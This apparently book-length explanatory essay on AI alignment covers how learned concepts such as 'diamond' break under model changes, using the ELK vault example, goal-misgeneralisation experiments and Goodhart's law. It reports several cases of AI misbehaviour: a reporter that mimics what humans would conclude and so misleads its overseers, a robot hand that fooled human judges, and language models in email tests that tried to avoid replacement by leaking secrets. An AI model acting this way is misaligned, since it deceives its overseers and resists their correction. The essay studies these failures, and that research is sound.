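Most people would expect a sensible agent that learns nuclear physics to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to keep making diamonds. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for this kind of rebinding. De Blanc's map is arguably a candidate, but it requires a complete list of both models' states, and nobody has such a list for a learned model.

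An agent with limited computing power cannot track every atom, so it needs a model with several levels of detail, which can treat an aeroplane as wings for one purpose and as atoms for another. Such a model might make rebinding easier. It could link a high-level entry for diamond, as a hard, clear material that scratches glass, to a low-level entry for carbon atoms that each have four carbon neighbours. When nuclei replace atoms at the lower level, the agent keeps the upper entry and links it to whatever now explains the hardness. A goal that refers to the upper entry then survives the change. However, moissanite is also hard and clear, so the upper entry would need something further to exclude it. Yudkowsky also knew of no proposal for how an agent should assign probabilities in a model with several levels, even with unlimited computing power.

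A more efficient representation can break an agent's utility function even if the agent learns no new physics. Suppose the agent running a diamond factory at first stores every atom, about $5 \times 10^{22}$ of them for a one-gram diamond. It then learns to store a crystal as a shape, a size and a list of flaws, which takes far less memory and predicts everything the factory needs. Its beliefs about chemistry have not changed, but a utility function that counts entries of type 6 (carbon) now returns zero for a warehouse full of diamonds.

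If programmers could read every such change, they might rewrite the function each time. Yudkowsky thought this could work for a system with known and stable algorithms. Pärnpuu wrote in 2016 that the problem had not yet arisen in practice, because programmers either designed the representation themselves or stayed in control of the training. Controlling the training offers less protection when nobody can read the representation it produces.

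### Categories that settle questions of value

Rebinding also requires choices that no discovery about physics can settle. While an agent knows only about atoms, "carbon" has a single meaning. Once it learns about neutrons, the word could mean any nucleus with six protons, or only carbon-12, which also has six neutrons and makes up about 99% of natural carbon. The choice between these rules made no difference in the old model, which did not distinguish isotopes, but now it affects what the agent does. If an atom counts only when it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, then about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond don't count, and a maximiser might build plants to separate isotopes before it made any crystals. It is also unclear whether carbon-14 should count, because half of any amount decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The designers may have good reasons to prefer one rule,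 but those reasons depend on what they want diamonds for.

Yudkowsky compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to valuing whole human minds, which clearly count as persons, and to rocks, which clearly don't. Then they learn that minds have parts and that a chimpanzee has some of them. It can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and lacks recursive language, in which phrases nest inside other phrases. Two people can agree on all these facts and still disagree about how much a chimpanzee's suffering matters. If one of them redefines "person" as a particular combination of brain regions and abilities, the definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, even if its author was thinking only of humans. A programmer who chose such a definition for technical convenience could unknowingly settle a moral question.

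Yudkowsky suggests that researchers might separate out a formal part of the problem. An agent would rebind "carbon" to at least carbon-12, recognise the other isotopes as unclear cases, and ask its programmers about them. But it must first find its programmers in its model. If it had identified them as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, the change that raised the question would also leave the agent unable to find them.

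### Making the model readable

AIXI-atomic failed because its programmers built in one theory of physics. They could instead build in a language that lets the agent state many theories, as long as they can read those theories. Yudkowsky's example is a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing how each influences others from one moment to the next. He believed that these networks can represent any program with limited memory, so the agent would give up little explanatory power. A goal could then refer to the cause of a picture, which is impossible with an arbitrary program. The hope is that the simplest accurate network will contain a category for diamond. But a network can also simulate another program that in turn simulates the world, just as classical atoms could form a computer. If that were the simplest accurate network, the variables the designers could read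 would describe the simulator rather than diamonds.

Even if the model is in a readable language, the designers have to pick out the right category. They could search the model for things made of six electrons, six protons and about as many neutrons, each bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The agent could repeat the search whenever its representation changes, which is an advantage over a fixed label. But the search works only if the designers guess correctly how the model will represent carbon. In a model of chemistry that leaves out protons and electrons, they could search only for things with four similar neighbours, a description that also fits silicon crystals. In a model that stores crystals as shapes and sizes, the search would find nothing.

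Alternatively, the designers could give the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever caused the pictures of diamonds. But a picture has many causes, including the stone, the light that bounced off it and the geological pressure that formed it. Pictures under different lamps would rule out any particular lamp, and pictures of synthetic diamonds would rule out geology. The pattern of light that reaches the camera is harder to rule out, because it separates the diamond pictures from the others at least as reliably as the stones do. Yudkowsky adds a more exotic risk, which he names after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Distant superintelligent systems could simulate the agent and so make the most probable cause of its camera data whatever they chose. This matters only for an agent advanced enough to reason about such systems.

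An agent whose goal is whatever an identification program finds may be able to influence what the program finds. For example, it might rearrange its own model so that the search for diamond returned sand. Yudkowsky therefore wanted an analysis showing that the agent would treat the identity of its goal as a fact about the past, which it could discover but not change.

### Whose model defines the goal

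All of these proposals take the designers' own concept of diamond for granted. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human concepts raise the same difficulty. He represents a person as an agent with a causal model over variables $X$, who acts to maximise $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$. Most of the variables are latent, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent, since the eyes register only light. People want others to be happy and not merely to look happy, so the inputs to $u$ are the true values of the latent variables, not the person's estimates. But these variables belong to the person's model, and another model may contain nothing like them. The pointers problem is to work out which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the person's latent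 variables, and what "correspond" means here.

Wentworth gives the example of a system that learns values by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank them. In some of the worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. People rank such a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise they miss the killings, so the system may learn that people want genocides kept out of the news. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but then they would have to predict each action's effects, and someone who lived before modern science could not have fitted genetic engineering into their model of the world. Observing people's choices is not enough either, because a person may care about strangers whose lives they cannot affect, and their choices will not reveal this.

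Wentworth concludes that a system meant to help people may make wrong predictions if it uses their model of the world, but that the things they value may not appear in a better model. He mentions someone who values the happiness of ghosts, and Pärnpuu describes a system whose goal is to find the sister of someone who has no sister. Pärnpuu argues that such goals need different treatment from changes in the level of detail, and that "ontology identification" is an umbrella term for several problems of unequal difficulty. Diamonds are probably among the easier cases. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a radically different model could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree helps to predict others. The same is true of diamonds, and research on natural abstractions examines how far such patterns carry over from one model to another.

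### Two reporters in a vault

If people and a machine have different models of the world, somebody needs to translate between them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* whether training could produce a reliable translator. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, described the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report* as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

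Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A learned predictor takes a camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some of these swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. The predictor must represent the interference somehow, or it could not predict the video so accurately. The researchers therefore consider training a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply reliable answers only for cases they understand, so the reporter has to generalise from those.

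Christiano and colleagues analyse what the reporter might learn by supposing that the predictor and people both reason with Bayesian networks. They want the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes the people's variables from the predictor's. The predictor may have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables and picks the matching value. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the actions and videos alone. Both reporters give the same answers in every case that people understand, so the training data don't favour either. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

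Better data may not remove the ambiguity. A person could operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then reveal what really happened. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong, but one that imitated an observer who checked for every trick a human could think of would get them right, so the data would not rule it out. AI assistants could teach people more science so that they could label harder cases. But reaching the predictor's knowledge in a form people understand might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. As a last resort, people could adopt whichever model predicts best. That model may have no variable for diamonds, and people who used it might then be unable to label anything except the video. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

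The researchers consider a mismatch over fundamental physics a useful illustration but an unlikely case. A mismatch could also arise if a system predicted society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. The researchers worry most about models that do much of their reasoning in ways that have no short description in human terms, and they think existing language models may already be partly like this.

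A penalty in the training objective might separate reporters that the data cannot. Penalising complexity should favour the translator as long as the translation is simpler than the full model of human reasoning that the simulator needs. That model has a fixed size, while the translation can get longer as the predictor grows, so for a large enough predictor the translator may be the more complex of the two. Penalising computing time has a similar limit, although Christiano and colleagues thought it more promising. A translator can reuse the predictor's computation of what happened, so training on questions that required hard inference might give it a lasting advantage. The researchers left open how to construct such questions.

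Another possible penalty applies to reporters that rely on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The translator can usually answer earlier, as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs. But suppose a robber rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear what people will believe, but not yet what will happen to the diamond. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe will finish before the translator and be wrong. The researchers also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. The simulator can, because it needs only the actions and videos, whereas the translator is specific to one predictor. But a simulator could escape this penalty by checking for the predictor it was trained with and giving nonsense answers with any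 other.

The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for further ideas. One strategy in *ELK prize results* starts from two worlds that produce identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken the diamond and hacked the camera. A simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn the reward by responding to any difference between the worlds, such as whether a stranger has entered the building. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Center aimed to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that someone will make the diamond appear to stay.

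The failures in the vault are all hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one coherent case in which it failed, however unlikely. They found it plausible at first sight that ordinary training would produce a translator, and in 2021 they could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. But they considered only questions with plain answers. Whether the diamond has left the room does not depend on anyone's values, so the ambiguity between the reporters would remain even if nobody ever had to decide about carbon-14.

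### Is diamond a misleading example?

The Arbital commenter who called the whole problem an artefact blamed the attempt to define diamond by hand. An early version of *diamond maximizer*, on the same site, shows how such definitions can go wrong. It counted carbon atoms with exactly three carbon neighbours, until a reader asked whether the number should be four. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours form graphite, so an agent with that utility function would have maximized graphite instead of diamond.

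The commenter argued that realistic proposals specify an agent's behaviour in terms of its perceptions and leave the agent to learn what a word such as "programmer" refers to. The procedure that first taught it the word could teach it again under a new physics. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust by themselves as its beliefs about physics changed. Six months later the commenter still considered this a serious concern, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have independently had the same response. This is a strong argument against treating new physics as the central problem. When physicists discovered nuclei, chemists worked out what "carbon" now referred to without being given a formula for it.

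The vault example is the best reply to the commenter. Nobody in it writes a definition of diamond, and the reporter learns from perceptions and human labels, much as the commenter recommends. The training still leaves open whether the reporter's answers will depend on the diamond or on what people would conclude from the video. If the training were repeated after the predictor's model changed, a reporter that had been translating correctly could become a simulator of those human conclusions, and people would see no difference in any case they understood. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but objected to describing it through diamonds. The commenter would still need to know how often ordinary training produces the wrong reporter, because Christiano and colleagues argued only that it could.

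## How a learned concept comes to differ from the intended one

The reporter in the vault can go wrong because two different rules give the same answers in every case that people can check. Any concept learned from examples has this weakness. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, trace the point to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A speaker points towards a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word might mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the speaker does will fit all three. Rane and colleagues also mention an image classifier that labelled pictures "wolf" because of the snow in the background. That mistake is easier to expose, since one picture of a wolf on grass would reveal it.

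Even in a small world, many concepts can fit the same labels. Suppose the designers label 12 of 20 kinds of stone. A yes-or-no concept also classifies the other eight, so $2^8 = 256$ different concepts fit the labels perfectly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the same situation for neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numerical settings $\theta$ so that the function $f_\theta$ scores well on the training data. Two sets of settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, may both score well there but disagree on new data. Which of them training finds depends on its inductive biases (its tendency to favour some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the network's random starting values.

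### Three concepts that fit the same labels

Suppose the tray from the earlier example holds cut diamonds and rough lumps of glass and quartz. A labeller touches each stone with a heat probe and calls it a diamond if it conducts heat well. At least three concepts fit every label: being diamond, looking like a cut diamond, and being something the labeller calls diamond. The table adds three stones that were not in the tray. Cubic zirconia is an imitation that conducts heat poorly, while moissanite conducts heat well enough to pass the probe test.

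| Stone | Is diamond | Looks like a cut diamond | Labeller calls it diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut diamond (in the tray) | yes | yes | yes |
| Lump of glass or quartz (in the tray) | no | no | no |
| Dull, uncut diamond | yes | no | yes |
| Cut cubic zirconia | no | yes | no |
| Cut moissanite | no | yes | yes |

Either the uncut diamond or the zirconia is enough to distinguish appearance from the other two concepts, and the designers can put both in the tray. Of these stones, only moissanite distinguishes diamond from what the labeller calls diamond. Adding it to the tray makes the problem worse, because the labeller will call it a diamond and that label will count as evidence against the intended concept.

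The designers could also give the labeller an electrical probe, since moissanite usually conducts electricity and diamond usually doesn't. But blue diamonds coloured by boron also conduct electricity, so the labeller would now reject those. Better instruments reduce the number of stones on which the two concepts differ, but on any stone where they still differ, the label matches the labeller's verdict by definition. Labels alone can therefore never be evidence for the intended concept over the labelling concept.

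### Do imperfect labels teach the labelling process?

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* relies on pretraining for this. It proposes rewarding an agent for approaching diamonds and penalising it for approaching other objects. One critic called the proposal's dependence on correct labels a fatal flaw. A concept of the labelling process, like the human simulator in the vault, would fit the labels even where the labellers made mistakes, so training would strengthen that concept at the expense of the concept of diamond.

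One can work out the size of this effect for an idealised learner that weighs concepts by Bayes' rule. Suppose that it halves a concept's initial weight for every extra bit needed to describe the concept, and that it allows any label to be wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Let the labelling concept take $c$ more bits to describe than the diamond concept, and let the labeller get $k$ stones wrong. The ratio of the two weights is then

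$$\frac{W_{\text{labelling}}}{W_{\text{diamond}}} = 2^{-c}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each mislabelled stone multiplies the ratio by 99. Even if the labelling concept takes 100 more bits to describe, it overtakes the diamond concept at the sixteenth mistake. Correctly labelled stones do not change the ratio, because both concepts predict them equally well.

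The proposal's author replied that the agent would already have a concept of diamond from its pretraining on images, text and human behaviour. It would never have seen anyone label its actions, so early rewards would attach to the concept it had. He imagined between 50 and 1,000 labelled occasions, and thought an occasional slip would only strengthen an incidental habit, such as turning round near a wall. Another defender added that neural networks tend to memorise exceptions and seldom infer the distant process that produced them. He pointed out that people, even neuroscientists who know about their own reward circuitry, don't usually end up pursuing its activation. He expected the agent to acquire many slightly different versions of the concept, and perhaps to prefer cut, shiny diamonds to plain slabs because its labellers did.

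The critic partly accepted this but answered that the agent only has to learn a simple pattern in the mistakes, without modeling the whole process. In one well-known experiment, people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball, and the robot learned to make it look that way by holding its hand in front of the ball. The critic also argued that having a concept of diamond is different from having a goal about diamonds, which combines that concept with others, such as approaching or producing. An agent that earns rewards for approaching diamonds might want to be near them and never think of making any.

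Nobody in this exchange had run the experiment. The reply from pretraining seems convincing for random mistakes, which have no short description and so make $c$ very large. The reply is much weaker for mistakes like the moissanite one, since "conducts heat well" is at least as short as any description of a crystal lattice.

### Wrong goals from correct rewards

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if the labeller never makes a mistake. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the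 coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored the coin.

The trained agents still responded to the coin to some extent. A player that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a player would miss an invisible coin. The agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often they missed it, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

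In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, or which choice was correct. The correct choice depends on what the designers wanted the line for, as with diamonds made of carbon-14.

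A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key let the agent earn more reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent treated collecting keys as an end in itself, routinely gathering all of them before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

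To distinguish a wrong goal from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. One explanation is an agent that pursues some reward function $R$. The other is a device that follows a fixed rule $d$ and has no goal. Each explanation averages over the possibilities, weighted by prior probabilities $\eta$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

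Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. An observer can then estimate which goal the system has, since the probability of $R$ given $\tau$ is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. But the observer is also learning from examples, and several goals may fit them. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right or heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and researchers needed further experiments to support the explanation that it was heading right.

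Shah and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other systems. One of their agents collected apples, worth a point each, and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. The agent trained in 25-step games, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games it often destroyed all the monsters, yet it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It could have inferred from its training that only apples earned points. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

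Another agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. An agent that merely stopped working would have scored about zero, and this one did stop working when the researchers turned its view upside down. The language model Gopher made a comparable mistake without any reinforcement learning. Its prompt contained ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknown quantities whose values it had to ask for before answering. When given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it still asked "What's 6?"

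More varied training fixed several of these failures, but only because the researchers knew what to vary. Designers who suspect that their agent relies on sparkle can add zirconia to the tray, but they can't choose a stone to rule out an alternative concept they haven't thought of. *CoinRun* (2023) tests a way around this problem, a concept extrapolation algorithm that lets an agent keep learning in new levels without any information about rewards there.

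### What language models take from ambiguous training

Language models learn from richer data than these agents, and their mistakes can be harder to foresee. Fine-tuning, which is extra training to adapt a finished model to some purpose, sometimes changes behaviour far outside that purpose. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups such cases with goal misgeneralisation. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Models trained on code with security flaws became misaligned on unrelated topics, and models trained on outdated bird names answered as if it were the nineteenth century. Training on a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

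Ye and colleagues had programs search for datasets that would cause a chosen behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, while looking like ordinary training data. They kept 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours. On a sample of 64, machine-learning researchers who read the data predicted a behaviour it would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model did so in 86%. These results show that people can read all the examples and still have little idea what a model will learn from them, though the language model's higher score suggests that the outcome was far from random. They don't show how often ordinary data has surprising effects, because the search selected for them.

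The concept a model learns depends partly on what it learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations, which expressed cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Models trained on the documents but not the conversations showed these values less strongly, so the conversations also contributed.

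Li and colleagues also found large effects in a more serious test. They put models in charge of a company's email, let them discover that they might be replaced, and gave them a chance to prevent it by harmful means, such as leaking secrets. Training on documents that explained why a model should accept replacement, followed by fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With many more of these conversations, though, the second model did about as well without the documents.

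The effects of documents used earlier in training may not last. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after further training in reasoning, and documents about aligned AI made no substantial difference in realistic tests. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which used different documents and a different model, reports a more favourable result for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose new traits carried over to unfamiliar situations after fine-tuning on chats.

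What a model learns from examples also depends on the context in which it sees them. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that a prompt that evokes an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can keep the model from showing the trait later, when the prompt is absent. The suggested explanation is that models generalise broadly by default, but a prompt that already accounts for the trait reduces the pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere. Only prompts with a relevant meaning worked, and the experiments did not cover reinforcement learning.

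This partly supports the reply from pretraining, but the cheese experiment worked because its designers chose the models' training text about cheese. Training data drawn from the whole internet also includes text about heat probes and about jewellers who mistake moissanite for diamond.

### Byrnes's dilemma

When a few examples leave the goal open, designers can continue training or stop. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that either choice leads to trouble. He considers a future AI that learns roughly as he thinks the brain does, with two processes running at once. One improves its model of the world, as when someone hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and changes a belief but no desires. The other adjusts its desires to predict reward, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it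 again.

The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward, including its flaws. If human approval is part of the reward, a sufficiently capable system may learn to want approval that it has extracted by threats. In the diamond example, if the reward came from the heat probe alone, the agent would eventually be content to deliver copper, which also conducts heat well. The designers could switch the second process off before that happens, but the agent would then keep whatever rough concept it had and have to apply it to cases the reward never covered. Byrnes calls the failure goal misgeneralisation when the desires do not update, and specification gaming when they update for the worse.

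Statisticians often stop training early to keep a model from fitting noise. This works if the pattern they want is simpler than the noise and the model learns it first. Byrnes doubts that desires work this way. "Don't be misleading" is no simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects a system to learn the second one first, because people show annoyance when they catch it misleading them. Such a system would have the wrong goal from the start, so stopping early would not help. The objection is weaker for diamonds, because the agent could plausibly learn what a diamond is before it learned the labeller's habits.

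A more selective approach would block only some updates. Byrnes thinks human compassion works like this. People learn it in the company of others, whose faces and voices trigger innate reactions, and they don't unlearn it when those people are absent, even though harming someone far away may bring no unpleasant consequences. He thinks designers might build something similar, but he has no finished plan. A commenter noted that a system could easily have the problems of too much and too little training at once, although those terms suggest a safe amount in between.

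### Carrying a concept into new cases

Byrnes sees two dangers in stopping early. The lesser is that the result depends on which desires the system happened to acquire first. The greater is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to cases that its training examples do not settle. On his account, a concept such as helpfulness is a loose set of associations that changes as the agent learns more. The associations agree in familiar cases, but a new option may fit some of them very well and others badly. His example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which might be helpful in one sense and a violation in another.

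A person facing such a case would consider it from several sides and notice how each version felt. Byrnes says that what an AI would do depends on its code. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also discard the confused concept and build new ones with no desires attached, which would leave it indifferent. This last case resembles de Blanc's agent, whose goal about temperature lost its meaning when its model of physics changed.

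Byrnes thinks concepts like "human flourishing" only seem to extend easily to any situation people can imagine. That apparent ease is why many people do not find this problem worrying. "Flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good", much as "firm" and "obstinate" describe the same behaviour with approval and disapproval. A person deciding whether some strange future counts as flourishing therefore asks whether it seems good to them, and says yes if it does. The concept always seems to fit because the person is relying on their own moral sense. An AI with the same concept but without that moral sense has only the concept's learned associations to go on, and Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that people would find blatant.

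The illusion is easy to see with "diamond" because calling something a diamond expresses little approval. People don't use their moral sense to decide whether hard amorphous carbon is diamond, so they notice at once that the concept doesn't settle the case and that they would have to ask what the diamonds are for. They ask the equivalent question about "flourishing" without noticing that they are doing so.

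Byrnes believes that truly new cases will still arise, just as the present day would have been new to an ancient Egyptian. Current language models already judge odd cases sensibly, and can give a reasonable answer when asked whether the people in a bizarre future are flourishing. But Byrnes argues that such cases aren't new to the model, because its training text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

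A commenter thought he was underestimating models like Claude, which can reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar situations using moral intuitions picked up from human writing and later training. The commenter also argued that much of human morality comes from culture, not instinct. For most of history hardly anyone objected to slavery, even among people who saw the suffering every day, and it took argument to change their feelings. It is also unclear whether people extend their own concepts well; an ancient Egyptian, for example, would probably be dismayed that the modern world neglects the worship of Ra.

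Byrnes conceded that he might have been thinking about the illusion partly in the wrong way. He thinks present language models are basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating people. He worries about later systems because he expects reinforcement learning to outweigh imitation, and eventually a new kind of AI that doesn't imitate people at all. He expects blatant failures, but admits that this expectation is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

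His answer about science fiction is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any case an examiner can describe is likely to resemble something in the training text. A fairer test would remove everything about one subject, such as organ transplants, from that text and then ask the model to judge a transplant from a description of the surgery. Even a good result would cover only the cases people chose to test, not those an agent chooses when it acts on its concept.

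## Why search finds the errors in a concept

An agent's search picks whatever scores highest under its concept, so a concept that is right about almost everything can still be wrong about the outcome the agent brings about. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The agent chooses plans by how well their outcomes score under its learned concept.
2. Some possible outcomes are false positives.
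3. The agent's search is capable enough to reach them.
4. At least one of them beats every true instance, because it scores higher or because it costs less.

If all four premises hold, the agent will bring about a false positive. Some researchers reject the first premise because they think an agent's values guide its search rather than grade the results. If they are wrong, the outcome depends on how often the agent can reach a false positive that scores higher than the real thing.

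### Ten thousand lookalikes

Suppose a diamond takes 100 units of resources to make and a lookalike takes 1, and the learned concept gives each a score of 1. With 10,000 units, the agent can make 100 diamonds or 10,000 lookalikes. It makes the lookalikes and no diamonds.

A budget $B$ spent on items with score $s$ and cost $c$ yields a total score of $Bs/c$, so the agent compares items by $s/c$. This ratio is 0.01 for a diamond, so a lookalike that costs 1 is a better buy if it scores above 0.01. Even if the concept gave each lookalike a nearly worthless score of 0.02, 10,000 of them would total 200 points, against 100 for the diamonds.

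After training, the agent produces only lookalikes, however rare they were in the training data. If one training stone in a million was a lookalike, a concept that accepts every lookalike still classifies 99.9999% of the stones correctly, which is why training didn't correct the mistake.

More search can still help. If the agent discovers a way to make real diamonds for half a unit each, it will make 20,000 of them, unless it also finds a cheaper imitation. The agent makes whatever satisfies the concept at the lowest cost, whether or not it is a diamond. Imitations have an advantage here because they only have to pass the concept's tests, while a diamond must also have all the properties that the concept leaves out.

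### The best of a million

Errors can also matter when every option requires the same resources. Suppose the agent keeps the highest-scoring of a million random options. Each option's score under the concept is $S = V + E$, where $V$ is its true value and $E$ is an independent error.

Let $V$ and $E$ both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of a true value $v$, given the score $s$, is then

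$$p(v \mid s) \;\propto\; e^{-v^2/2}\,e^{-(s-v)^2/2} \;\propto\; e^{-(v-s/2)^2},$$

which is a bell curve centred on $s/2$. On average, half of any score is true value and half is error. The largest of a million standard normal draws is about 4.86 on average, and the sum of two such variables has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the winning score is about $4.86\sqrt2 \approx 6.9$. The winner's true value is about 3.4. A perfect judge would have found an option worth 4.86, so the errors cost the agent some value, but it does far better than it would by picking at random.

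Now let the error follow Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is also bell-shaped, but extreme values are much more common. Its density $f(e)$ is proportional to $(3+e^2)^{-2}$, and the chance of an error above a large number $x$ is about $1.1/x^3$. The largest of a million errors is therefore around 100, while true values almost never exceed 5, so the winning score is also around 100. When $s$ is this large, $\ln f(s-v)$ rises by about $4s/(s^2+3)$ for each unit of $v$. This gives

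$$p(v \mid s) \;\propto\; e^{-v^2/2}\,f(s-v) \;\approx\; \text{constant}\times e^{-v^2/2\,+\,4sv/(s^2+3)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid s] \approx \frac{4s}{s^2+3}.$$

At a score of 100, the expected true value is about 0.04, barely better than a random option. The table shows what happens as the agent compares more options.

| Options compared | Winning score, normal error | True value, normal error | Typical winning score, Student's $t$ error | True value, Student's $t$ error |
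|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 1 billion | 8.6 | 4.3 | 1,000 | 0.004 |

More search always helps when errors are normal, though by less each time, but with the heavier-tailed errors it helps only at first. In that case, an option's expected true value rises to about 1 at a score slightly above 3, which is typical of the best of a few dozen options, and falls at higher scores. If true values had the heavy tail and errors were normal, the same calculation would give a winner with a score of 100 an expected error of only 0.04, so searching longer would be well worthwhile.

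A more accurate concept does not necessarily solve the problem. If every $t$-distributed error were ten times smaller, the correlation between score and true value over all options would be above 0.98, but the highest-scoring option of a million would typically have a score of about 10 and a true value of about 0.4. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare compared with large true values, and ordinary accuracy tests reveal very little about that.

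El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Both calculations above assume that errors are independent of true values, which is unrealistic for a learned concept because an agent that overrates one piece of moissanite will overrate them all. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account without assuming independence.

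### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These are only some of the ways a score can differ from a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but can observe only a metric $M$, so the regulator keeps the states of the world in which $M$ exceeds some threshold. They describe four ways this can go wrong.

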